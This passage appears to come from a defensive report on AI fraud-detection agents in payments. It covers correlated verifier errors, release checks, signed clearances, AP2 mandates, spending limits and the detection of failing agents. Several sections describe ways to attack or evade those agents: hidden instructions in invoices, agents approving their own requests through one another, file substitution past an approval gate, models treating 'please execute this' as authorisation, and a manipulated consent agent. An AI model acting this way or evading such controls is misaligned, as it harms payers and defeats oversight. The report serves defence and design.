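*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens when a system adds more checks of the same kind and all of them must accept. The paper is about AI models checking other models' answers, but the mathematics also applies to payments.

Suppose that 400 of the firm's 500 daily frauds are easy to spot and 100 are hard, and that each check misses 2% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones. The first check lets through 8 easy frauds and 42 hard ones, which is 10% of the total. Hard frauds were 20% of those reaching the first check, but they are 84% of those reaching the second. The second check is as good as the first, but it lets through about 18 of the remaining 50 because most of them are hard. A third check would still let through about 7, since nearly all of those 18 are hard.

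Han generalises this by giving every case its own probability *α* of fooling a check. A case fools *k* checks with probability *α*ᵏ, so the overall miss rate is the average of *α*ᵏ over all cases. As *k* grows, the cases with the highest *α* dominate that average. To get exact numbers, he assumes that *α* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A fraud that has already passed *j* checks then passes the next one with probability

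(*ms* + *j*) / (*s* + *j*), where *s* = 1/*r* − 1.

With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.3, the first check misses 10% of the frauds that reach it, the second 37%, the third 52% and the tenth 81%.

Han compares this with independent checks in a system where half the answers are wrong before checking and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. His figures are the share of accepted answers that are wrong, not miss rates. The last two columns below apply his formula to the payment firm.

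| Number of checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, *r* = 0.3 | Frauds a day at the firm, independent | Frauds a day at the firm, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 0.005 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 0.00000005 | 1.0 |

With *r* at 0.3, ten checks let through one fraud a day, whereas a firm that trusted the figures for independent checks would expect one in about 55,000 years.

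Some frauds may fool every check of a given kind. If 5 of the 500 look exactly like honest payments in the data that all the checks use, at least 5 get through each day, however many checks the firm adds. The overcharging sellers in Srivastava and Paul's experiment come close to being this kind of fraud, since the detector flagged them less often than it flagged honest sessions.

More checks can also do harm, because each one rejects some good cases. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62.3% with twenty, because the extra checks remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. A fraud check that stopped a third of honest payments would be useless, so a bank would have trouble with its customers long before it added enough checks to see this decline.

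Han tested his methods only on synthetic data. He generated 4,000 cases with a known correlation of 0.30 and recovered 0.27 from two verdicts per case and almost exactly 0.30 from three or more. His formula also predicted the results of longer chains of checks. These tests show that the method can find a pattern Han built into the data, but real checks might not follow that pattern. The limit was much harder to measure than the correlation. With five verdicts per case, he could barely distinguish cases that always fool a check from cases that fool it 97% of the time.

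### How correlated are the errors of real models?

Nobody appears to have published a value of *r* for two fraud-detection agents, so the closest measurements come from other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models were wrong about 32% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

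Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more similar models could never make the panel worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

Kohli's results also test Han's theory on real models. With Kohli's average error rate and correlation, Han's formula predicts that all nine models will be wrong on 4.7% of items and all nine right on 28.8%. The actual figures were 5.1% and 29.0%. The fit is close, though this is only one data set and neither author makes the comparison.

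Larger groups of models may fail together more often than such calculations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all of them fail. A bank with two checks can calculate how often both fail from *r* and the miss rates, but a bank with three has to count the frauds that got past all of them.

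Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more models but used a different measure. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This figure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not a value of *r*. It does suggest that the models share misconceptions, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the corresponding rate of agreement on wrong answers was 87%.

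The Colombian study also illustrates why a bank should be careful with research on voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote overrules a single model that disagrees, but if any check can stop a payment, one model is enough to block a fraud or, by mistake, an honest payment.

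#### A second agent that reviews the first one's work

A bank might save money by having a cheap second agent read the first agent's report rather than investigate the payment. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on maths problems. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model but 55% of those from a model 28 times larger. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on 12 sets of maths, knowledge and reasoning questions.

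On harder problems, a stronger reviewer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%, but it also rejected some correct answers, since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. When Rajput and colleagues estimated the error rate from the reviewer's verdicts, the estimate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, so the system could not measure its own failures. A bank likewise needs evidence from outside its two checks, such as customers' complaints, to know what both miss.

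### Evidence from payments

The best evidence from real payments comes from a trial by Pay.UK, which runs Britain's main systems for transfers between bank accounts. Three companies built models to examine past transfers across many banks, so they could follow money in a way no single bank can. *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) reports an average "uplift" in fraud detection of 40%, with five false alarms for each fraud found, but does not define uplift.

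Visa, one of the three companies, reports that its model identified 54% of the frauds that had already passed the banks' own checks. At the example firm, a second check with that record would reduce the frauds that get through from 50 a day to 23. If the two checks were independent and each missed 10% of frauds, 5 a day would get through.

The value of *r* implied by this result depends on how much fraud Visa's model misses overall, which Visa does not report. If the model and the banks' checks each miss 10% of fraud, *r* is 0.4, and if each misses 30%, *r* is about 0.23. Visa sells the model. The trial also used past payments, so criminals had no chance to adapt to it. A second agent that sees only the bank's own data would probably miss more of the fraud that the first one misses.

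Help Net Security's *Visa enhances A2A Protect to stop fraud before money leaves the account* repeats a newer claim that the product increased fraud detection by 75% in its first six months of use. That is possible only if existing checks caught at most 57% of fraud, so a bank whose checks already catch more than that could not expect the same gain.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* found a smaller benefit. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, worked with the Bank of England to simulate 308 million payments between 1.8 million accounts, some of which belonged to money launderers. Models using the banks' data found 44% of the criminal accounts, models using the payment system's more limited data found 39%, and the two together found 49%. For types of laundering absent from the training data, the bank models found 33%, the payment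 system models found 31%, and the two together found 41%.

The gain was small partly because the researchers kept the number of alerts the same in each case. Two separate checks that could each stop a payment would catch more fraud, but also stop more honest payments. *Project Hertha* therefore gives a fair estimate of what extra information adds when a bank cannot accept more false alarms, but not a value for *r*. It found that training the banks' models to use the payment system's score worked better than taking the higher of the two scores.

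Language models seem to share weaknesses in fraud detection too. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), several models judged whether text messages were scams. All of them, including one trained specifically to detect fraud, did worst on messages in which the sender pretends to have texted the wrong number in order to start a conversation. These messages often contain nothing suspicious, so a second model reading the same text has little more evidence to use than the first.

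Models' false alarms may overlap less than their misses. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of an intrusion. Working from the raw logs, they raised 37 different false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. If fraud-detection agents behave the same way, nearly all of a second agent's false declines will be payments the first would have approved, while many of the frauds it catches will be ones the first had already stopped.

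### When both checks are compromised

The correlation *r* describes the mistakes of two checks that are working normally, but it doesn't measure whether one attacker could take over both. Two agents with independent errors may still accept commands from the same administrator's account. Two copies of one model at different companies would make nearly the same mistakes, but a thief who stole one company's credentials could control only that company's copy.

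Suppose each of the firm's two checks is compromised 1% of the time, and both are compromised at once 0.2% of the time. A compromised check clears every fraud, while a working one misses 10% of frauds. When both work, *r* is 0.3.

| State | Share of the time | Frauds let through a day | Value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks work | 98.2% | 18.5 | €7,400 |
| One is compromised | 1.6% | 50 | €20,000 |
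| Both are compromised | 0.2% | 500 | €200,000 |

The long-run average is about 20 frauds a day, barely more than when both checks work, because the days when both fail raise it by only one. But both fail 0.2% of the time, or about one week every ten years, and the firm would lose about €1.4 million in that week. With a single check, it would face five such weeks. If attackers compromised the two checks independently, both would be down at once for only about nine hours in ten years.

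The average is also too low because it is based on criminals sending 500 frauds a day even when both checks are compromised. An attacker who had compromised both would know it and could send far more. A more patient attacker might clear only a few chosen payments a day and keep control for longer. In either case, the bank should estimate how much it could lose while both checks are compromised, and plan for that amount separately from its average losses.

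### What to separate first

Two checks can share much more than a model.

| What the checks share | Does it make their errors overlap? | Can one attack reach both? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Only if they choose similar settings | Yes |
| Credentials | No | Yes |
| Customer data | Strongly | Yes, if someone alters the records |
| Training data and fraud labels | Strongly | Yes, through poisoning |
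| Model | Strongly | Probably, with the same hidden instruction |
| Vendor | Slightly | Yes, through a breach or a bad update |

No study has compared all the ways to separate two checks, so any ranking is partly a matter of judgment. Giving the checks separate credentials and administrators should come first. This does nothing for ordinary errors, but without it an attacker with a single stolen password can cause the worst case in the previous table at will. It also doesn't require a second vendor or a better model.

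Giving the second agent different evidence is probably the best way to reduce overlapping errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that different types of model made positively correlated errors on the same tables of data. When the models shared the most informative data fields, the differences between them almost disappeared. Visa's model and the payment system in *Project Hertha* both found criminals that the banks had missed, and both had information that the banks lacked. Separate evidence also protects against a faulty data feed, which would mislead two otherwise independent agents if both relied on it.

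Separate training data and labels rank third. If both checks are trained on the same records, and the bank has wrongly labelled a fraud as honest, both will learn to clear similar payments. Fully separate labels are hard to obtain because a bank sees only its own customers' complaints, but a supplier that trains on other banks' cases can provide some.

Choosing a second model from a different vendor reduces shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's experiment, the errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. At the example firm, that difference would stop about two more frauds a day. The pair with the most similar errors, at 0.60, was a model from Anthropic and one from Google. Chen also found only small differences between pairs from the same developer and pairs from different developers. A second vendor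 is still worthwhile as protection against a breach or a bad update, unless its product is built on the first vendor's model. Many banks may also depend on the same supplier, and one failure could then affect all of them.

Running the same model twice is the weakest option. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. They accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, and the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. When a model was asked to start again without seeing the original answer, it still made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the instructions barely changed the correlations, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

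Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. They had the model identify a detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. For an invoice, the equivalent would be to check whether the account number matches the one on the supplier's earlier invoices, which a bank can do without AI, instead of asking again whether the payment looks fraudulent.

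### Payments chosen to pass both checks

The formulas above treat fraud as a fixed mixture of easy and hard cases, but criminals can change the mixture. If they gave up on the 400 easy frauds in the earlier example and sent 500 hard ones, 210 would pass the first check and 88 would pass both, compared with 18 before, even though neither check had become worse. A value of *r* that a bank measures on last year's fraud may therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

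Criminals do not need to understand either model to do this. They can choose a type of fraud that models generally miss, such as the wrong-number messages, or keep making small changes until a payment succeeds. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) cites earlier research in which small, targeted edits to scam messages made language models much worse at recognising them.

Changes that fool one model often fool another. Nearly all the frauds that Fok and colleagues altered to evade one model also evaded a second model trained on the same data. If the models' errors on those frauds had been independent, the second model should have caught most of them. Instructions hidden in an invoice could also fool both agents if both read it. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites a public competition in which all 13 leading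 models were vulnerable to such instructions, although an instruction that works on one model will not necessarily work on another.

A second check still makes the criminal's task harder. A payment has to pass both checks, and if the bank does not reveal which one it failed, the criminal learns less from each failed attempt. The second check helps most when it relies on something the criminal cannot easily change, such as the history of the receiving account at another bank, and least when both agents read the same invoice, because the criminal may have written it.

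## What should be verified before the money is released?

A second check protects a payment only if the money cannot move without it. A release check enforces this. It is a program between the payment agent and the bank's payment system that compares each order with its clearance and rejects the order if anything is missing or wrong. It applies separation of duties, a rule banks followed long before they had computers, which prevents any single party from both proposing and approving a sensitive action.

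### From two clerks to two agents

Under dual approval, one bank employee enters a large transfer and another approves it, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* calls this "separation of function" and credits Clark and Wilson with establishing it in computer security.

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned the practice into a model for computer systems in 1987. They argued that businesses usually care more about whether their records are correct than about keeping them secret, which was the main concern of military security. In their model, staff can change important records only through approved programs. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which records, and logs every change. Whoever approves a program may not run it. In one of their examples,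 a company pays for goods only after staff have authorised the order, recorded the delivery and recorded the invoice, and no one person can do all of it. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting that specialists held in response to the model in October 1987.

Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible separation of duties even though it broke Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described a dynamic form of separation, in which a person's permissions depend on what that person has already done. A clerk may enter some payments and approve others, but may never approve a payment that the same clerk entered. A release check for AI agents similarly needs a record of which agent proposed the payment, as well as what each agent may do in general.

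Under the earlier test, separation of duties removes every minimal sufficient coalition with only one member. It works less reliably for agents than for clerks, because two agents may share a model or an administrator. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, written by lawyers, advises companies that controls built around a human clicking "approve" may need to be redesigned.

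### What the clearance has to contain

In the earlier example, an attacker replaced a builder's account number after the fraud-detection agent had cleared a £2,000 payment. To prevent this, the clearance should list the payee, the payee's account number, the account the money will come from, the amount and the currency. The release check then compares these details with the order about to go to the bank, and blocks the order if they differ.

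The release check should examine the final payment order, never the payment agent's description of it. Jing built a similar gate for AI agents that run commands on a computer. It used hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anything in a file changes. The first version hashed the agent's request but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval for one file and then substitute another. In a live test, two of seven substitutions went through and deleted a decoy file. After Jing added a hash of the file itself, none of the seven ran.

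The clearance also needs a digital signature. The fraud-detection agent's system signs it with a secret key, and the release check uses the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures depend on cryptography. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

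A signature stays valid even after the facts change, so the clearance should expire. If an investigation takes 17 seconds, a clearance that lasts a few minutes probably gives the payment agent enough time to place the order.

Finally, each clearance should work only once. Otherwise a genuine clearance for one £2,000 payment could release ten of them. One version of Jing's gate had this fault and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse a clearance. Making clearances single-use raised the figure to 100%. The gate's records had looked normal, and Jing found the fault only by using a clearance twice.

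Single use is harder to enforce when many payments arrive together. The example firm handles a million payments a day, or about 12 a second, so two orders could arrive with the same clearance at almost the same time. The release check must look up the clearance and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Jing's log lost 10% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did. If a lost record had marked a clearance as used, the clearance might work again. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

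### Who checks the clearance

The release check should be ordinary software with fixed rules rather than a language model. Jing gave three language models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) a written instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and they allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. A model asked about the same case five times gave the same decision every time in only 49% to 71% of cases.

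The 78.1% is a worst case because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions, and somebody could have denied those requests. But it never refused outright, and it treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation. A payment agent that treats an order to pay as proof of approval would make the same mistake.

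Neither agent should be able to change the release check's rules, limits, list of trusted keys or log, because a limit doesn't constrain the payment agent if that agent can raise it. Following Clark and Wilson, the people who approve changes to these settings should not also operate the agents. Each key should have only one purpose, so that the payment agent's key can sign orders but not clearances. Any helper agent should have the same restrictions as the agent that starts it. Otherwise, the payment agent could start a helper to approve the payment.

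### A test of such a gate

In Jing's full system, a planner drafts an action, a gate applies 17 fixed rules to it, an executor carries it out if the gate has approved it, and an auditor later reviews the log. All four run inside a sandbox, an operating system restriction on where a program can write or delete files. Jing assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent but could not alter the gate, its rules or the log.

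With no gate, 115 of 117 attempts to carry out a forbidden operation succeeded (98.3%). The gate and its approvals reduced this to 36 (30.8%), and adding the sandbox reduced it to 9 (7.7%). A bank that tested only its rules would not know how much of its protection came from other controls, such as the sandbox.

In payments, the nearest equivalent of a sandbox is probably a restriction on the account itself. A business could give its payment agent an account that holds only a week's spending, or one from which the bank will pay only listed suppliers. These restrictions still work if the release check is faulty.

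The final figure is less reliable than it looks because Jing calculated it with a model of the sandbox. In a test of 66 of the attacks on the real sandbox, a similar share succeeded (7.6%), but they were not the ones the model had predicted would succeed.

The system also refused six of 54 honest tasks (11.1%), though with so few tasks the true rate could be from 5% to 22%. All six refusals came from the sandbox. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox blocked, so an agent could get approval for a task and then be unable to do it. Banks could create the same problem by setting a lower limit on the account than in the release check.

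None of this involved payments, where the rule itself may be hard to write, since "do not pay a fraudster" is harder to put into software than "do not delete this file."

### A valid signature on a false clearance

The release check described so far confirms that the fraud-detection agent cleared this exact payment. If an attacker controls that agent, the agent can examine a fraudulent payment, state its account and amount correctly, and sign a clearance that passes the check.

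| What goes wrong | Does verifying the clearance stop the payment? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the payee or amount after the clearance | Yes |
| Someone uses an old clearance again | Yes |
| The payment agent pays without a clearance | Yes |
| Someone steals the fraud-detection agent's key | Only after the bank revokes the key |
| Someone changes the fraud-detection agent's prompt | Only if the clearance names the prompt's version and the release check rejects unapproved ones |
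| A hidden instruction misleads the fraud-detection agent | No |
| A criminal shapes the payment to look normal | No |
| The fraud-detection agent has faulty data | No |

Verification blocks several ways of stealing money, including some that would work even if the fraud-detection agent made no mistakes. But the agent remains a single point of failure for any fraud it clears. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, has a similar weakness.

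#### Mandates in AP2

AP2 addresses whether the customer authorised a purchase, not whether the purchase is fraudulent. Its documentation describes signed digital records, called mandates, in which tampering can be detected. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the customer authorised the purchase, and a payment mandate shows the firms handling the money that the customer authorised the payment. UCP's *ap2 mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, requires both because one protects the business and the other protects the funds.

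When the customer is present, an AI shopping agent fills a basket and the merchant signs its contents and price. The customer then approves the purchase on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. Both mandates contain a hash of what the merchant signed, so nobody can use them for a different basket.

Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added purchases that the agent makes after the customer has left. The customer first signs an open mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum price. When the agent later finds a product, it uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for that purchase. According to the AP2 specification, the firms that verify a purchase always receive closed mandates, and when the customer is absent, they also check them against the customer's limits. Each closed mandate works only once, but an open mandate can cover several purchases if they stay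 within its limits on budget and repetition.

Version 0.1 had weaker protection against reuse. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined how mandates could be replayed or applied in the wrong context despite their signatures and expiry times. Other protocols have adopted similar safeguards. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* describes a protocol called MPP, which ties an approval to a particular request, makes it expire, guards against duplicates and provides receipts.

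#### The $50 camera

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one configuration. No complete public AP2 system existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

In one demonstration, a customer asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The shopping agent includes a consent agent, whose job is to compare the proposed mandate with the customer's request and warn if they differ. An update then changes the consent agent's prompt so that it accepts differences that the circumstances seem to justify. A dishonest merchant says its $50 camera may need up to $80 of "headroom". The consent agent accepts this and gives no warning. The customer sees the $80 ceiling presented as a technicality and signs an open mandate, and the merchant charges $80.

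Every signature in this case is genuine. The customer saw the higher figure, so the attack also depends on the customer trusting a system that had stopped checking. A bank that relies on a fraud-detection agent's clearance is in much the same position.

Aviv and colleagues recommend treating prompts and thresholds as controlled software, with an approved version number and a record of every change. They would also have fixed software, rather than the model, compare the mandate's maximum with the customer's $50, and nothing the merchant wrote could justify raising it. The screen would show the exact maximum and a notice that the mandate did not restrict who could receive the money.

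These fixes work because the customer's limit is a number that software can compare with another. They do not protect against an administrator who can both write and approve a bad prompt. Confirming that they work is also harder than specifying them. The team's scanner for such weaknesses missed the merchant's manipulation in all five test runs on a system of several cooperating agents.

Another demonstration, closer still to a false clearance, used Google's sample software, in which the shopping agent supplies fraud-risk data along with the payment mandate. The firms receiving the data did not verify where it came from, so a fraudster running the shopping agent could declare the purchase low-risk and avoid an extra identity check. Aviv and colleagues propose accepting risk data only if an authorised source has signed it. That would stop fraudsters from clearing their own payments, but a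 compromised agent that the bank had authorised to sign could still clear fraudulent ones.

### Evidence of its own

To stop a false clearance, the release check needs evidence that the fraud-detection agent did not supply. Each source of evidence catches different frauds.

The release check should request the payee name check itself, because a compromised agent could falsely report a match. The name should come from the customer's existing records, because if the payment agent copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, they will match when both belong to the criminal. Some legitimate payments will also fail the check, for instance when a builder trades under one name and banks under another. No name check catches a scam in which the customer pays the intended payee.

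Payment details should be confirmed through another channel. When a supplier appears to have changed its account number, somebody can call the supplier on a number that was already on file. The number on the new invoice isn't safe to use, because a forger could have put it there. For a customer's payment, the bank can send the payee and amount to the customer's phone and wait for an answer. The release check should generate that message from the payment order, because an agent's summary could leave out an important detail. This works well against a compromised agent, but poorly against a scam in which the customer wants to make the payment.

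Holding a payment for a few hours gives the customer time to reconsider and other banks time to report the receiving account. It also removes the main benefit of an instant transfer. A delay doesn't detect fraud by itself, so the bank needs to know what information it is waiting for.

A person can weigh evidence that fits no rule, but needs time to do it. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, express this as a condition. Human monitoring can prevent a payment only if

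time to detect + time to notify + time to assess + time to stop ≤ time left before the payment.

An instant transfer leaves too little time for an analyst to review it, so the release check has to hold the payment order first. The analyst and any second agent both need to see the original invoice and account history, not just the fraud-detection agent's report.

Kurz and colleagues recommend giving each held payment a responsible employee, a review deadline and a date for updating the customer. If nobody acts by the deadline, the case should go to someone more senior. The payment should stay on hold, because otherwise fraudulent payments could go through whenever staff were too busy to review them.

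### Limits on the total

Some false clearances will get past all of these checks, but a cumulative limit restricts how much they can cost. Two recent papers show what such limits guarantee.

Kurz and colleagues start from a problem of timing. Suppose a payment agent may spend 70 units and proposes two payments of 40. Each fits the limit if the software checks it against the unused budget, but together they come to 80. The release check therefore has to verify

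amount already committed + new payment ≤ limit

and record the new payment in the same indivisible step. At that moment it should also confirm that nobody has withdrawn the agent's authority since the fraud check, and that the bank's reserves or insurance could cover the loss if the payment turned out badly. Cover has to suit the payment. An insurance policy that excludes a particular loss adds nothing, however large it is, and when the researchers pooled all the cover and ignored such exclusions, they admitted payments that lacked real cover in 69 of 576 cases.

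The timing of the check was tested on 144 simulated sequences of events, 123 of which should have ended with no payment. Software that checked the current state released none of those 123 payments, while software that relied on the state at the time of the earlier assessment released 23. In those 23 cases the assessment could have been correct when it was made, so a clearance alone should not be enough to release the money, even when the fraud-detection agent is sound.

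Kurz and colleagues also prove that the limit holds under some demanding assumptions. Every payment must pass through the same check, and every payment and withdrawal of authority must update one reliable record in a definite sequence. The limit must also stay fixed. When they reduced limits or reserves after a payment had been committed, some totals exceeded the new limit even though the check had worked. Their tests used fixed rules and invented amounts, with no language model and no connection to a real payment system. The guarantee covers only the bank's internal decision, not errors in carrying out the payment order afterwards.

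Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *ActWithin* how much a compromised payment agent could send to the wrong recipients while staying inside its permissions. In their example, a business must make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. It approves an alternative recipient for each and allows one correction. It then decides to send the 12-unit payment to the alternative recipient, but the software that executes payments cannot yet verify this decision.

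Allowing only one correction, whatever its size, limits losses more than capping the total value of corrections at 12 units, the lowest cap that permits the correction the business wants. Under the 12-unit cap, the compromised agent can send the 12-unit payment to its old recipient and redirect all three 4-unit payments, so 24 units go to the wrong places. If it can make only one correction, it can redirect only one of the small payments, and the worst loss is 12 + 4 = 16 units.

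In the example, no rule can reduce the worst loss below 16 units without blocking some legitimate plan, because the agent could carry out a plan that the business had approved but not chosen, and the software has no evidence to distinguish it from the chosen one. When each correction changes only the recipient, the worst loss under a limit of *q* corrections is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments. Allowing two corrections in the example would put all 24 units at risk.

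The advantage over a limit on the amount was about 16% to 17% in batches of 16 to 64 simulated payments when up to a quarter of them could be corrected, but only 2.7% on another set of payment records with one correction allowed. Having a limit that the agent cannot change therefore matters more than which of the two kinds is used.

Zheng and colleagues assume that the business has listed every permitted recipient honestly, that an attacker cannot forge the business's signature, and that the software keeping count is sound. If a false clearance has put a criminal's account on the list, the calculation treats a planned payment to it as correct. Under their assumptions, the risk falls to zero if every payment can wait until the software verifies which plan is current. That is a strong argument for reserving instant transfers for payments that cannot wait.

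### The cost of stopping honest payments

Applying a strict second check to every payment would block many honest ones. At the example firm, a check that wrongly stopped just 1% of honest payments would stop about 10,000 of them a day to catch at most the 50 frauds that the first agent misses. That is at least 200 false declines for each fraud caught.

The 50 frauds are worth €20,000, so the check saves money only if a false decline costs less than €2. If a false decline costs €5 in staff time and lost goodwill, the firm spends €50,000 a day to save €20,000. Reviewing 10,000 stopped payments at five minutes each would take analysts 833 hours, a full day's work for about 120 people.

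If the first agent has been compromised and clears all 500 frauds, worth €200,000, the second check makes 20 false declines for each fraud it catches and is clearly worthwhile. But checking every payment would break even on average only if the first agent were compromised about one day in six. That estimate assumes that criminals send no more fraud than usual, and they might send far more. Even so, a bank has good reason to look for a cheaper arrangement than checking everything equally.

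A further check on a payment is worth its cost if

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

*L* is the loss from a fraud and *C* the cost of a false decline, as in the earlier calculation of when to stop a payment. The probability that the payment is a fraud the first agent has missed is *p*, the share of such frauds the new check catches is *d*, and the share of honest payments it wrongly stops is *f*. If the check catches every fraud and stops 1% of honest payments, and each false decline costs €5, the right-hand side is about 5 cents.

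The table applies this to four invented payments. It assumes that 20,000 of the firm's million daily payments go to new payees, and that these include 40 of the 50 missed frauds.

| Payment | Chance of a missed fraud | Loss if released | Expected loss | Worth checking at 5 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase, four-fifths recoverable | 0.005% | €80 | 0.4 cents | No |
| Average irrevocable payment | 0.005% | €400 | 2 cents | No |
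| Irrevocable payment to a new payee | 0.2% | €400 | 80 cents | Yes |
| Large irrevocable payment | 0.005% | €40,000 | €2 | Yes |

Limiting the second check to new payees would cut false declines from 10,000 a day to about 200, while still catching up to 40 frauds. Even a much stricter check on these payments could save money. If it stopped 5% of honest payments to new payees, it would cause about 1,000 false declines, costing €5,000, and prevent up to €16,000 of fraud.

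The strictest checks therefore belong on irrevocable payments that are large or go to a new payee. A known supplier with a new account number should count as new. An account should continue to count as new for some weeks after its first payment, because otherwise a €1 transfer would be enough to make it familiar. For large payments the bank should use a higher *C*, since wrongly stopping a house purchase does more damage than wrongly stopping a coffee purchase. A phone call before the payment is due may be better than a refusal on the day.

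Criminals who learn these rules will prefer payments that avoid them, and a compromised fraud-detection agent would clear those as well. The bank can release small payments to familiar payees on that agent's clearance alone, but limit the total each customer's payment agent can send this way. Once the total reaches the limit, the next payment, however small, goes through the stricter check.

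## How can a failing fraud-detection agent be found and stopped?

Limits and a release check reduce losses from false clearances, but a failing fraud-detection agent keeps clearing fraudulent payments until somebody notices. A bank can count how many payments the agent refuses, insert test payments that it should flag, have people review a random sample of cleared payments, or wait for customers to report fraud. Refusal counts and test payments can reveal within an hour that the agent has stopped working. They may miss an agent that clears fraud for only one attacker, and the bank may need weeks to find it through reviews or customer reports.

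No bank or regulator appears to have published how long any of these methods takes to find a failing fraud detector. The times can be calculated for the example firm, which handles a million payments a day, 500 of them fraudulent, and normally lets 50 of those through.

### Counting refusals

Suppose the firm's agent normally refuses 450 fraudulent and 2,000 honest payments a day. If it began clearing everything, the approval rate would rise from 99.755% to 100%, which is easy to overlook on a chart, but refusals would fall from 2,450 a day to none. If refusals normally occur at a steady rate, the firm would expect 17 every ten minutes, and the chance of seeing none while the agent is working normally is less than one in ten million. An alarm for a drop in refusals could therefore go off within minutes.

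If a compromised agent cleared every fraud but still stopped honest payments, refusals would fall by 18%, from 2,450 to 2,000 a day. Chance alone moves the daily figure by only about 50 (√2,450 ≈ 50), but weekends and holidays also affect it, so the firm might need a few days to be sure that something was wrong. If the agent cleared an extra 20 frauds a day for one attacker, refusals would not change at all.

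Payment firms publish little about how they detect failing fraud-detection agents. One exception is *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, by Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express. Their algorithm uses statistical process control, a technique from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range.

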